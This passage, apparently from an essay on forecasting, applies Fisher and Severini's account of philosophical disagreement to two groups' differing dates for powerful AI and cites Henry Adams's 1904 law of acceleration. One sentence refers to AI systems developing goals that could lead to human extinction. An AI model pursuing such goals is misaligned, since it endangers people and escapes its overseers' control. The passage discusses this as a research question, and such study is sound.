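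Fisher and Severini set aside whether AI's effects will be good or bad, so applying their argument to catastrophe requires some care. Rosenberg's two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming this century, which removes one of the disagreements that Fisher and Severini describe. The 405-year gap between the groups' dates, 2045 and 2450, looks much more like the kind of disagreement they mean, because the sceptics' dates rest on a view of how fast history moves. The groups also disagreed on more technical questions, such as how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and experiments on training can provide evidence on those.

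Even when a disagreement is called philosophical, some answers to it can be better than others. Fisher and Severini recount how the historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration in 1904 by extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.
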